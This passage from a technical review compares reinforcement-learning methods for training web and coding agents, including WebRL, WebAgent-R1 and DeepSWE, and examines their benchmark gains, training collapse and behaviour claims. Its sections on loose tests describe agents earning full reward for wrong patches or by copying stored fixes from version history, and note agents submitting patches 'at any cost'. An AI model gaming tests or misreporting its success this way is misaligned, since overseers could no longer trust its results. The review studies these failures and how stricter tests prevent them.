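| Imitation | 20.6% | 34 | 22.4% | 37 |
| Filtered imitation | 23.0% | 38 | 24.8% | 41 |
| AWR | 28.5% | 47 | 27.9% | 46 |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 50 | 31.5% | 52 |
| WebRL | 42.4% | 70 | 43.0% | 71 |

Llama-3.1-8B is an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B is an open model of similar size from Zhipu AI. The training methods rank in the same order on both models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama solved 49.1% of the tasks when trained with WebRL and 23.0% when trained by imitation.

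WebRL's lead of about 20 tasks over DigiRL is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. Qi and colleagues repeated WebRL with four random seeds, and its accuracy after the last phase was always higher than the other methods'. They also tried three prompts for writing the new tasks, which gave accuracies of 42.4%, 40.6% and 43.6%.

However, the results reflect differences in training data as well as in the learning algorithms. Filtered imitation and AWR learned only from attempts recorded during WebRL's first phase. DigiRL made fresh attempts over eight rounds, but always at the tasks from that phase. WebRL received 500 new tasks in every phase, so it practised on about eight times as many different generated tasks as DigiRL.

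Qi and colleagues did two further runs to examine why WebRL outperformed DigiRL. DigiRL improved considerably when it also received new tasks each phase, but it stayed below WebRL. Without new tasks, WebRL did only slightly better than DigiRL. The supply of suitable practice tasks seems to explain most of WebRL's advantage, and the way WebRL learns from those tasks explains a smaller part.

The comparison between filtered imitation and AWR is cleaner because both learned from the same recorded attempts. AWR solved nine more tasks with Llama and five more with GLM. Weighting actions by their advantage plausibly helped, but these differences are small for a benchmark of 165 tasks.

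Other groups have reported lower scores for WebRL. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 35.1% on WebArena-Lite for Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, after WebRL training. *DynaWeb* (2026) lists 26.7% on WebArena for Llama-3.1-8B agents trained with WebRL, and describes the training as offline, meaning the agent learns from attempts collected beforehand. Neither exactly repeats the original study. The Gemma result uses a different model, and the *DynaWeb* figure may cover a different set of tasks. Still, these results suggest that a group adopting WebRL should not count on reaching 42%.

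### Removing one component at a time

The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B with parts of WebRL removed. Full WebRL raised the imitation model from 20.6% to 42.4%. Without the replay buffer it ended at 24.8%, and without both the buffer and the drift penalty it ended at 20.0%, one task below its starting point. Two versions that kept the buffer, one without the drift penalty and one without the new tasks, finished between 32.7% and 34.5%.

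WebRL solved 29 fewer tasks when the buffer was removed, and 13 to 16 fewer when either the penalty or the new tasks were removed. These losses add up to far more than the 36 tasks WebRL gained in total, so the components must depend on one another. This makes sense because a stream of new tasks causes the forgetting that the buffer and the penalty are there to prevent, while an agent that practises the same tasks in every phase needs both less.

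The buffer's large effect may also come from continued practice on expert solutions, because WebRL fills the buffer with the original demonstrations before the agent has added any successes. Removing the buffer therefore removes both these demonstrations and the agent's past successes. Replaying only one of the two would show which mattered more.

### Loops, failed searches and longer tasks

SWE-RL's claims about behaviour were based on selected excerpts. Qi and colleagues went further by sorting each Llama-3.1-8B agent's failures into four types: getting stuck partway, failing to recover from an error, stopping at the wrong page, and never making a reasonable attempt.

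Agents that got stuck usually repeated an action without making progress. In tasks that involved reading tables on the shop's administration site, imitation-trained agents tended to keep scrolling down. Scrolling is common in the demonstrations, so a model that copies one action at a time can learn to do it too often. WebRL's agent got stuck much less often than the imitation and filtered-imitation agents.

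WebRL was also better at recovering from mistakes. In the paper's example, the agent searches the map for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" (CMU is Carnegie Mellon University). When the search doesn't return what it needs, the agent shortens the query to "Pharmacy near CMU" and tries again. WebRL also had the lowest rates of stopping at the wrong page and of making no reasonable attempt.

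These counts are better evidence than a few chosen transcripts, but part of the pattern comes from the higher success rate. The imitation agent failed 131 tasks and WebRL's agent failed 95, so every error type would have become about 27% less common even if the mix of errors had stayed the same. Showing that training changed how the agent fails would require comparing each error's share of failed attempts. Qi and colleagues also don't describe how they assigned failures to the four types, and the pharmacy search is a single case. Determining whether the agent gained a new ability to rephrase a search, or only used an old one more often, would require testing the untrained model on the same failed searches.

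Large models also get stuck in scrolling loops. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5 and found these loops among the most frequent faults, along with unfinished exploration and premature answers. So WebRL reduced a weakness that is common among web agents and probably has causes beyond imitation of one set of demonstrations.

The results by task length are consistent with the error counts. Agents trained by imitation and filtered imitation succeeded clearly less often as tasks got longer. DigiRL did better on medium-length tasks but struggled with tasks of more than ten steps, where WebRL kept a large advantage. Qi and colleagues attribute that advantage to training WebRL on gradually harder tasks.

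However, the way they measured length favours the strongest agent. They defined a task's length as the number of steps in the shortest successful attempt by any of the models, and left out tasks that no model solved. If only WebRL solves a twelve-step task, the task counts as a success for WebRL and a failure for the other models, but if WebRL fails too, the task is left out. The strongest agent therefore looks better on long tasks than it would on a set chosen in advance. This bias doesn't affect its advantage on instructions with more separate requirements, because the number of requirements depends only on the wording of the task.

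### WebAgent-R1: simpler rewards and fresh attempts

Wei and colleagues removed the judge model, the critic, the replay buffer and the generated tasks. WebAgent-R1 trains on WebArena's existing tasks and takes its 0/1 reward from the benchmark's rules. The agent attempts each task several times in parallel browser windows, and a multi-turn form of GRPO compares the attempts. The method keeps a small penalty for drift.

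Every update uses attempts by the current version of the agent, which is called on-policy training. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs out of an account and must then edit the user's profile. If the training data comes from an older version that never logged out, it contains no example of logging back in. On-policy training puts the agent in the situations that its current behaviour creates.

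The parallel attempts may not be fully independent. *WEBSERV* (2025) points out that WebAgent-R1 lets several agents use the same web server, which can lead to interference and unstable training. Separate browsers keep separate logins and cookies, but forum posts and orders are stored on the shared server. If one attempt edits a post, another could earn a reward or fail because of that edit rather than its own actions. GRPO would then compare attempts made under different conditions.

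Wei and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, reward rises quickly, and the agent writes more text and takes more actions per task. In the second, reward levels off with some fluctuation while the number of actions falls. In the third, reward starts rising again, but slowly, and the number of actions stabilizes. Both models they trained, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, followed this pattern.

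WebAgent-R1 interprets the phases as learning basic skills, exploring different strategies, and settling on a stable one. The agent does seem to have become more efficient in the middle phase, since it earned about as much reward with fewer actions. There is less evidence that it was exploring, because reward and action counts don't show whether it tried different approaches. The boundaries between the phases also come from interpreting the curves, not from a test.

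The training formula could also have affected the number of actions. It averages over the actions in an attempt, so if advantages are equal, each action in a successful five-step attempt gets four times the weight of each action in a successful twenty-step attempt. This favours short successes, but it also weakens the penalty on each action in a long failure. Episode length can therefore rise or fall without any change in skill.

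More interaction did help in other tests. When Wei and colleagues changed the prompt so that models had to write down their thinking before each action, the untrained Qwen model went from 6 to 17 interactions per task, and its success rate rose from 3.2% to 6.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 5 to 10 interactions, and its success rate rose from 15.9% to 36.9%. The prompt changed both the thinking and the number of interactions, so we can't separate their effects using these figures. In another test, raising only the maximum number of interactions also improved results for both prompted and trained agents.

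That finding doesn't hold everywhere. Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a budget of either 15 or 25 steps, in a harness that kept a written record of its progress. Human review found that it solved 58 tasks with 15 steps and 57 with 25. Extra steps help an agent that is still making progress, but not one that just keeps scrolling.

### Three starting points for the same training

The most informative experiment in the WebAgent-R1 paper applies the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Qwen2.5-3B that differ in their earlier training.

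| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | Slightly lower |
| Imitation of ordinary demonstrations | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Imitation with long written reasoning | 24.5% | 30.3% |

Without a warm start, the model often produced incomplete actions, such as a typing command with no text, and it rarely earned a reward. At a success rate of 6.1%, all eight attempts would fail in at least 60% of groups of eight.

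The model could not learn the action format from WebAgent-R1's reward alone, because the reward is 0 both when a malformed action ruins an attempt and when a sensible attempt falls short. SWE-RL penalizes bad formatting, which let its model learn the format first. A small reward for valid actions might therefore have partly replaced the warm start.

The result also depends on the model. DeepSWE learned to repair software without a warm start, but it began from a much larger model that could already use its tools. Warm starts remain common for small web agents. *OpenWebRL* (2026), for example, first trains its 4-billion-parameter model to imitate a small set of attempts by a stronger model, before training it on live websites.

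After ordinary imitation training, reinforcement learning added 13.9 percentage points, or 23 tasks. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the method itself. The model had already learned the action format from the demonstrations, so better formatting probably explains much less of this gain than it did in SWE-RL.

For the version with long reasoning, Wei and colleagues used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to add explanations to the demonstrations. An ordinary demonstration has a short note before each action, such as a description of the reports menu that the agent is about to click. The added explanation takes several sentences to cover why the reports menu is the right choice and the other options are not. QwQ-32B was given the next action before it wrote each explanation, so the agent learned from justifications of known actions rather than from the reasoning used to choose them.

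The long explanations gave the model a better start, but reinforcement learning then added only 5.8 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up fixed patterns of reasoning and tried fewer alternatives during training. Their explanation is plausible, since nearly identical attempts give GRPO little to compare. Comparing how varied the two imitation models' attempts are, or comparing their pass@k, would test it directly.

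The final scores of 33.9% and 30.3% are six tasks apart, too few to show that ordinary demonstrations prepare the model better. The difference between the two gains is larger, but it is calculated from four scores, each with its own sampling error. The experiment gives good reason to use some form of warm start with a model this small, but its evidence against long reasoning is only suggestive.

### A gap of four tasks

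WebAgent-R1 with Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 74 of 165 tasks (44.8%). Wei and colleagues present this as a clear improvement over the earlier methods, including WebRL, which succeeded on 70 (42.4%).

Differences as small as the 2.4 points between WebAgent-R1 and WebRL often arise by chance. When Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 extra written guidance, it solved 20 tasks that it had not solved without the guidance but failed 14 that it had, and the net gain of six was not statistically significant (paired test, p = 0.39). *Back to Basics* (2026) compares web agents on the same benchmark as WebAgent-R1 and WebRL, with three runs each. Differences of 2.2 to 3.7 points could have been chance, while one of 5.6 points was statistically significant. The gap between WebAgent-R1 and WebRL is also smaller than the spread of five tasks that Qi and colleagues got by rewording the prompt for new tasks.

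The scoring errors that Gan and colleagues found could also hide or create such a gap. If one of the trained agents phrased its answers in a way the scoring rules accept more often, it could gain four tasks without being better at using websites.

A more basic problem with treating the two scores as competing results is that WebAgent-R1's Llama run started from WebRL's publicly released checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. WebRL used thousands of extra tasks written by GPT-4o, while WebAgent-R1 used only the original ones, and Wei and colleagues state in an appendix that they started from the checkpoint to make the comparison fair. They don't specify there which stage of WebRL's training it came from.

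Wei and colleagues probably started from the finished agent. The code page for *WebRL* (2024), from the Tsinghua research group THUDM, has the fully trained agents available for download, but only the code and data needed to train the imitation model. The model card for Zhipu AI's *WebRL-Llama-3.1-8B* lists a score of 42.4% on WebArena-Lite for that download. If Wei and colleagues used it, their method raised the score from 70 tasks to 74 for an agent that had already benefited from WebRL's training, including its generated tasks.

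The paper describes the Llama run as beginning with a rapid gain in basic skills, which fits this reading less well, since the agent could already solve 42% of the test tasks. It may have needed to adjust to WebAgent-R1's different prompt and response format. If the run instead began from an imitation model near 20.6%, the simpler method matched WebRL with far fewer tasks, which would be a much more impressive result.

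The Qwen run doesn't have this uncertainty. WebRL's released agents were based on other models, and the Qwen agent improved from 20.0% after imitation training to 33.9% after reinforcement learning on the original tasks alone. This improvement shows that a 0/1 reward and fresh attempts can train a small web agent after imitation training, without a judge model or a critic. A test of whether WebRL's extra parts are worth adding would need to start both methods from the same imitation model and give them equal numbers of tasks and attempts.

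### Practice on the test sites

All these agents practised on the same websites they were tested on, so they could learn where the shop's bestseller report is, how its date fields work and how to create a new section in the forum.

The tasks also overlap in form. In the task format on THUDM's code page, each instruction is a template with details such as names or dates filled in. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) cites the many similar tasks in the full WebArena set as a reason to test on WebArena-Lite. The smaller test set is more varied, but the training tasks come from the same collection and may still be similar to the test tasks. WebRL's generated tasks add practice of the same kind, since they begin from failed training tasks and keep their names.

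This matters more for comparisons with commercial models than for comparisons between training methods, because every trained agent practised on the same sites, though WebRL's practised on more tasks. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent solved 44.8% of the tasks, while OpenAI's o3, given only a prompt and no practice on these sites, solved 39.4%. The small agent's familiarity with the sites could account for its lead of nine tasks, so the result is not evidence that it would also beat o3 on a website that neither model has used.

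## Open training runs in which coding agents are rewarded for passing tests

Researchers tested the web agents described above on the websites they had practised on. Coding agents are easier to test on projects they haven't seen, since GitHub has far more projects than any benchmark uses. For DeepSWE, released in July 2025, Together AI and its partners took 4,500 repair tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of software projects set up so that an agent can run their code and tests. They left out projects that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. The agent's pass@1 on that benchmark rose from 23% to 42%, and practice on the test projects can't explain the gain.

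Three later reports help show which parts of this result are general and which are specific to one recipe. Golubev and colleagues, most of them at the cloud company Nebius, published one in August 2025. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained their agents to imitate larger models. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why such training often breaks down. All four runs, including DeepSWE, rewarded agents for passing tests and raised the score on SWE-bench Verified. Three of the four reports also found that agents took more steps as training went on. In the main text, none of the four reports gives a count of how often agents consider unusual inputs or run a project's existing tests, the two habits that Together AI describes first among DeepSWE's emergent behaviours.

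### 200 training steps

DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that writes out its thinking before it acts. Training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors. At each step, the agent made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. Over 200 steps, it made about 102,000 attempts, and each task came up roughly three times.

An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selected set of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The set included tests of the repair and regression tests. SWE-bench's official scoring allows 30 minutes. The shorter limit speeds up training, but a correct patch earns 0 if the project's tests take more than five minutes to run.

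The final pass@1 of 42.2% is an average over 16 runs. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 71.0% of the benchmark's 500 issues (pass@16). To choose which attempt to submit, the team combined two models. One, trained on correct and incorrect patches, judged the attempts without running any code. The other wrote new tests, and the team favoured patches that passed most of them. The selected attempt solved 59.0% of the issues, or 57.9% when chosen from only eight attempts.

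Together AI presented 59% as the best result for an open model. On single attempts, however, its table shows its model scoring below Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that scored 46.6% in a different harness. Allowing longer attempts did little to close that gap, as raising the context limit beyond 32,000 tokens added at most 2 points.

Part of the rise from 23% may also come from the agent learning to submit its work before it runs out of steps, rather than from better repairs. The training curve counts an attempt as a success only if the agent submits and the patch passes every test, so an agent that submits in time more often will score higher even if its patches stay the same. A similar doubt applied to SWE-RL, where much of the gain came from better formatting.

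### Gains from different starting points

The table shows the score on SWE-bench Verified before and after reinforcement learning.

| Run | Starting model | Imitation training first | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | None | 23% | 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Its own successful attempts | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Larger models' successful attempts | 57.8% | 61.4% |
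| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Larger models' successful attempts | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, R2E-Gym only | Qwen3.5-4B | None | 47.4% | 62.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, selected tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | None | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, selected tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | None | 56.2% | 65.7% |

The methods can't be ranked by these scores, because the models, harnesses and limits all differ. The 4-billion-parameter agent from Liu and colleagues ended far above DeepSWE, which is eight times its size, but it started above DeepSWE's final score. Liu and colleagues report results on 483 of the 500 issues, and they used the same issues to pick the best version of each agent, which somewhat inflates the scores. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, which they kept for the final test, the smaller agent still improved from 25.0% to 38.3%.

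Reinforcement learning added least where imitation had already produced most of the improvement. Imitation raised the score of Song and colleagues' larger model from 6.2% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then added 3.6 points, or 18 issues. That gain is less than twice the usual standard error of about 2 points for a paired comparison. The smaller model's gain of 5.8 points is less likely to be due to chance. When a separate model chose the best of eight attempts, the larger model scored 70.2% before reinforcement learning and 70.8% after, a difference of three issues.

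Together AI had less success with imitation. It trained four versions of Qwen3-32B to copy attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without written thinking. These models scored slightly below an existing imitation-trained agent with a published score of 40.2%, so imitation alone had brought them almost to the level DeepSWE reached by reinforcement learning. A further 100 iterations of reinforcement learning did not improve them. The later results show that an imitation-trained model can still improve, so the lack of improvement here was probably due to the details of Together AI's runs.

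Training on two other collections of repair tasks, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, also brought little improvement. Often every attempt in a group failed, so there were no differences in reward for GRPO to use. The team thinks R2E-Gym worked better because it has enough tasks at each level of difficulty for the agent to keep improving.

Even on R2E-Gym, many attempts are wasted. In the first 127 updates of one run by Liu and colleagues, 35.0% of attempts were in groups that all failed and 16.6% were in groups that all succeeded. They therefore dropped a task once the agent had solved it in all eight attempts, or had failed all eight attempts three times in a row. Dropping the tasks the agent kept failing saved computing time but made no clear difference to the score.

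DeepSWE also tried reinforcement learning with the model's thinking switched off, and again saw limited improvement. It notes that Claude 4 does about equally well on the benchmark with thinking on or off, and suggests that its own model may have been too small to manage without written thinking.

The two-stage run by Golubev and colleagues shows why one benchmark isn't enough to judge such gains. The first stage raised the score from 20.5% to 35.7%, and the second, with twice the context and twice the step limit, raised it to 39.0%. On newer GitHub issues from May and June, which the agent had not trained on, the first stage raised the scores from 22.5% to 36.5% and from 21.0% to 31.2%, respectively. After the second stage they were 35.0% and 31.7%, which gives no sign of a further gain. These monthly sets are small, however, with standard errors of up to 1.6 points, so they might miss a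 modest one.

### How DeepSWE changed GRPO

Together AI calls its version of the algorithm GRPO++ and took most of the changes from earlier work on reasoning models. GRPO++ has a higher upper clipping limit, which lets an unlikely token gain probability faster. It removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which WebRL depended on. It also omits the entropy term, which rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, because this term made the choices increasingly random until training collapsed.

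DeepSWE also changes how an attempt's length affects training. Standard GRPO, like WebAgent-R1's training formula, penalizes each token less when a failed attempt is long. DeepSWE divides the loss by the same constant for every attempt, so a token counts equally whether the attempt is long or short.

The advantage is simpler too. It is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in the group, with no division by the standard deviation:

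A_i = R_i − mean(R of the other attempts)

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets +1.00 and each failure gets −0.14. If four succeed, each success gets +0.57 and each failure gets −0.57. A lone success therefore counts 1.75 times as much as one of four, compared with 2.65 times under standard GRPO. This reduces the influence of tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

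Together AI compared GRPO++ with GRPO on FrozenLake, a simple grid game, so the result is weak evidence about software repair. Liu and colleagues later tested similar choices on R2E-Gym, changing one setting at a time and averaging the score over ten points in training. The score was 49.2% when each attempt had equal weight, whatever its length, and 52.6% when each token had equal weight. It was 50.2% with division by the standard deviation and 51.9% without. They treat differences below about 2 points as noise, so only the result on length is reasonably clear. However, the run that divided by the standard deviation later became unstable, and its score fell to 42.3% at one point.

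### Attempts that run out of time

Together AI lists two of the changes as its own: leaving out the entropy term, and compact filtering. Compact filtering removes an attempt from the loss if it reaches the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute time limit. The model then learns nothing from that attempt, even if its patch passes the tests.

The filter keeps training from rewarding accidental success. Suppose the agent fixes a bug in its first ten steps but doesn't realise it, then edits unrelated files until it runs out of steps, and the patch happens to pass. Without the filter, training would make the aimless edits more likely along with the fix. As this happens in more groups, the agent spends more of its attempts on aimless edits and risks breaking code that already worked. Together AI attributes the reward collapse it saw without the filter to the build-up of such habits.

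The evidence for the filter is a pair of reward curves for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, trained with and without it. The curves support the claim that filtering prevented or delayed a collapse. They are weaker evidence that accidental success caused the collapse, because the filter also removes failed attempts that ran out of time. Counting the correct patches among the removed attempts could have tested this.

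Filtering also changes the agent's incentives. Removing an attempt from the loss has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, as if it were average, while a submitted failure gets a negative advantage if any other attempt succeeds. So when the agent's patch is probably wrong, training favours continuing until the limit over submitting. Together AI argues that the rule encourages careful testing, because only a deliberate submission can earn a reward, but it could equally encourage the agent to put off submitting.

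Golubev and colleagues raise a related objection. Many of their longest attempts came from an agent stuck in a loop, and a trainer that discards these attempts never penalises the looping. They kept such attempts and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each step beyond a threshold:

penalty = (steps − threshold) / (step limit − threshold)

With a threshold of ten steps and a limit of 40, a successful attempt earns 0.5 if it takes 25 steps and nothing if it takes 40.

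When Song and colleagues applied DeepSWE's filter to their imitation-trained model, the reward declined until training collapsed. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. The team tested the patches these attempts left behind and found that 24.3% were correct, so roughly one in 20 of all attempts had solved its task but received no reward.

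When an attempt ran out of time, they submitted its unfinished patch automatically and gave it half the normal reward if it passed. They used four attempts per task and the same form of advantage as DeepSWE. Suppose one attempt submits a correct patch, one runs out of time with a correct patch, and two fail. Their advantages are +0.83, +0.17, −0.50 and −0.50. If two attempts submit correct patches and only one fails, the late success gets −0.17 instead. Training therefore reinforces late successes when success is rare and pushes the agent to finish sooner once success is common.

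This rule rewards some of the same accidental successes that DeepSWE's developers wanted to exclude, yet the reward kept rising. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model and the tasks, since DeepSWE had no imitation training and was trained on easier problems. This explanation is plausible but untested. Their comparison also changed both whether late attempts count and the reward they receive, so it can't show which change prevented the collapse. If the imitation-trained versions of DeepSWE used compact filtering, this result might also explain why they failed to improve.

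Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule in their R2E-Gym run. An attempt that reaches a limit earns 0 even if its patch is correct, but it stays in the training data, so it gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. This rule also worked, though the run had many other safeguards. How a trainer treats unfinished attempts matters, but the four reports don't show that any one rule is best.

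### Training that improves and then collapses

To study collapse directly, Liu and colleagues picked 160 tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts, then trained it on them repeatedly. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With two public training recipes, the model reached about 70% and then training became unstable. In one case, the share of attempts that the agent submitted suddenly dropped from 96% to 61%, and the average reward fell to 36.2% before recovering within two updates.

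The other recipe collapsed by its 11th pass over the tasks. It is asynchronous, so the model keeps writing new attempts while the trainer updates its weights. This saves time, but a long attempt can begin under one version of the model and end under another.

Some of the trouble came from the programs that read a model's commands, which often repair malformed commands and run them. If the attempt then succeeds, training reinforces the mistake. Liu and colleagues tried 13 kinds of malformed output on four public training programs, and each program still ran a command in most of the cases that applied to it. When one field appeared twice, several programs kept only the second value, so they deleted a folder when the first value was a command to list files and the second was a command to delete the folder.

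The team required an exact submission command and ended an attempt at its first invalid action, with no reward. The agent then reached 74.5%, but this run also collapsed, starting in its 42nd pass. A stricter check on the model's raw text stopped the collapse, and the agent peaked at 87.3%. Finally, the team made the program that generates attempts and the program that trains on them handle numbers the same way, and used fewer attempts from outdated versions of the model. With all these changes, the agent averaged 95.8% between passes 200 and 230.

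A smaller mismatch disrupted Golubev and colleagues' training run. A software update switched on filters that stop the model from choosing very unlikely tokens, so the probabilities in the training formula no longer matched those that had produced the attempts. Scores improved at first, then declined after 5 to 10 iterations. They recovered after the team switched the filters off.

DeepSWE used each task only about three times, so its rising curve doesn't show whether the gain would have lasted. Performance can also fall while training reward stays steady. In Liu and colleagues' run on selected tasks, the 4-billion-parameter agent peaked at 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified after 250 steps, then lost 8.6 points over the next 200. Its training reward barely moved because the calculation counted every retired task as still solvable. When the team retested a sample of these tasks, the average reward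 had dropped from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The 9-billion-parameter agent stayed at about 0.97. The team suspects that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain old tasks while learning new ones.

### Tests that accept a wrong patch

Stable training still depends on tests that distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues used a larger model to examine 17,861 tasks from three public collections. The tasks had all passed the standard check that their tests fail on the broken code and pass on the official fix. The model wrote plausible but incorrect patches and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, it found a wrong patch that earned full reward. Subtracting the published counts for the other two collections leaves 986 such tasks from R2E-Gym, the source of DeepSWE's training data. In another 17.6% of tasks, the tests rejected a correct patch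 that differed from the official one.

The team then wrote stricter tests for 4,889 of the tasks whose tests were loose, and trained the same model on those tasks twice, once with the old tests and once with the new. Only the tests differed between the two runs. The agent trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps.

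The agent with the stricter tests appeared to learn its training tasks more slowly. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of them in all eight attempts, against 40.9% for the agent with the old tests. Some of the old-test agent's higher figure must have come from patches that passed without fixing the bug. Most of the report's comparisons rest on one training run per arm, but in this one the agent with the stricter tests did better at every point where the team compared the two.

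An agent can get an unearned reward by passing loose tests or by copying a fix stored in a project's version history. Song and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also blocked access to these stored fixes.

### Which behaviours the reports measured

The evidence that DeepSWE's behaviour changed ranges from training curves to a few selected examples. Only some of this evidence has a counterpart in the later runs.

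| Reported change | Evidence for DeepSWE | Evidence from later runs |
|---|---|---|
| More steps per attempt | Training curve | Average steps rose in two runs |
| Less thinking per step | Two training curves | No matching before-and-after figure |
| More thinking on hard steps than easy ones | Selected examples | No count |
| Considering unusual inputs | Selected examples | No count |
| Running existing tests | Selected examples | More shell commands in one run, with tests not counted separately |

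Together AI's published curves show that the average length of the model's responses fell during training while the number of steps rose, so the agent was writing less at each step. The team credits compact filtering, but the curves come from a single run with the filter on, so they can't establish the cause. The limits alone might have caused the change, because an attempt that fills its context with long thoughts can't earn a reward, which favours agents that think briefly and act more often.

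DeepSWE is also said to adjust its thinking to the difficulty of each step. In the examples given, it used about 2,000 tokens to locate a bug and 100 to 200 for a search. A falling average doesn't support the claim, since the average would also fall if every step became shorter in the same proportion. The untrained model may already have thought longer about a bug than about scrolling through a file. Comparing the length of each type of step before and after training would show whether training changed how the model divides its thinking among them.

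### More steps in later runs

Golubev and colleagues tracked their agent on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In the second stage of training, the average number of steps grew considerably, as did the number of attempts that ended with a submit command. They suggest that the agent was reasoning at greater length about harder tasks. But the second stage also doubled the context and the step limit, so attempts could continue past the point where the harness had previously cut them off. Each extra step also reduced the reward by less. If the penalty still began after ten steps, a successful attempt of 40 steps now earned 0.57 instead of nothing.

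Song and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they tested their agent before and after reinforcement learning with the same limit of 150 turns. The average rose from about 94 turns to 111. After reinforcement learning, the agent's attempts clustered between 120 and 140 turns, whereas the imitation-trained agent tended to submit earlier. The set-up may explain part of this increase. During reinforcement learning, the harness showed the number of remaining steps after every action, which could have taught the agent to use most of its allowance.

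Taking more turns did not always go with higher scores. As Song and colleagues increased the amount of imitation data, the score rose while the average number of turns fell from about 115 to 94. After reinforcement learning, they gave the agent a tool that finds where a function is defined and trained it to imitate attempts that used the tool. The average fell to 92 turns, and the score was almost unchanged, at 61.0% compared with 61.4%. Many of the extra turns were therefore unnecessary, at least for an agent with a better way to navigate the code.

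Penalising long attempts is a risky way to remove them. In one test by Liu and colleagues, a penalty on turns and input text helped the agent reach 60.0% after 250 updates, but its score collapsed to 20.3% by update 350. Golubev and colleagues trained with their penalty for more than 100 iterations and report no collapse, so the effect must depend on the form of the penalty or the rest of the training setup.

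### Edge cases and existing tests

In the main example of how DeepSWE checks its work, the agent has fixed a bug and its own test script passes. It then reviews the fix, thinks of edge cases that might cause problems, and writes a longer script to test them. Next, it looks for the project's regression tests and runs them. Together AI reports that the agent learned to consider edge cases during training, and that it always seems to look for the relevant tests.

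A patch that breaks a selected regression test earns no reward, which gives some reason to expect this. But as with SWE-RL's excerpts, there is no count from the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training changed the habit.

The prompt could also be responsible for these checks. Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, recommends running the agent with R2E-Gym's prompts, and the training report doesn't discuss whether those include instructions to make such checks. Other prompts do, including the one from Golubev and colleagues described earlier, and Liu and colleagues ask their agent to run a relevant public test before submitting. A fair comparison would use the same prompt and count the agent's checks on the same issues before and after training.

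Song and colleagues come closest to such a count by sorting their agent's actions by tool. After reinforcement learning, the agent ran more shell commands and replaced text in files more often. They take this as a sign of repeated testing and debugging, but a shell command can also search the code or list a folder, and their categories don't separate these uses.

More testing doesn't always help. Among the unfinished attempts that Song and colleagues examined, some agents had a correct patch but kept rechecking it, and others wrote tests so strict that their own repairs couldn't pass. Golubev and colleagues describe the opposite fault, an agent that submits a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to be right. Their test score is 0 for either a wrong patch or no patch, so the agent isn't rewarded for reporting that it hasn't found a solution. They suggest training it to state its confidence,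 which would let it stop or try again when a patch is doubtful.

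## Training on live websites and testing on unfamiliar ones

Coding agents have tests to score their work, and the agents in WebRL and WebAgent-R1 trained on copies of five websites. Live websites, by contrast, change without notice, and some block the agent. They also have no built-in rule for determining whether the agent completed the task, so a judge model has to supply the reward.

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and raised its success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites they had removed from the training tasks. *OpenWebRL* raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 39.3% to 68.4% on three public benchmarks, but does not report keeping the test websites out of training. In both studies, language models judged the final tests as well as the training, so their errors affect the reported scores too.

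### Pages that change, block or fail

An online shop may show different products on each visit, so the same clicks can lead to different results. Sites can also block automated visitors, and Bai and colleagues found that this happened more often as training went on. They used GPT-4o to detect blocks and stopped choosing tasks from sites that frequently blocked the agent. *OpenWebRL* retries failed page loads and records whether the agent or the website caused a failure. It can also exclude an attempt from training if the browser or the judge fails, so that the agent isn't penalised for that failure.

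Both agents work from screenshots and click at coordinates in the image. Screenshots take up so much context that a 30-step episode can exceed 64,000 tokens, so both teams use text as the agent's memory. WebGym's agent writes down useful facts and its progress at every step. OpenWebRL's agent sees only the latest screenshot, its own earlier reasoning, and short messages from the browser, such as a note that the last scroll did not move the page.

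Fixed scoring rules also go out of date. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, give the example of a task that asks who a company's chief executive is. The stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one, but a judge model can check the agent's answer against the page the agent visited.

### When attempts share a server

Self-hosted websites avoid most of these problems, but they can produce false rewards when parallel attempts share a server, as WebAgent-R1's did. Suppose eight attempts must each cancel the same order in a shop, and one cancels it before the others finish. A rule that checks the order's status then gives all eight a reward of 1, even if the other seven failed, so GRPO learns nothing from the one real success.

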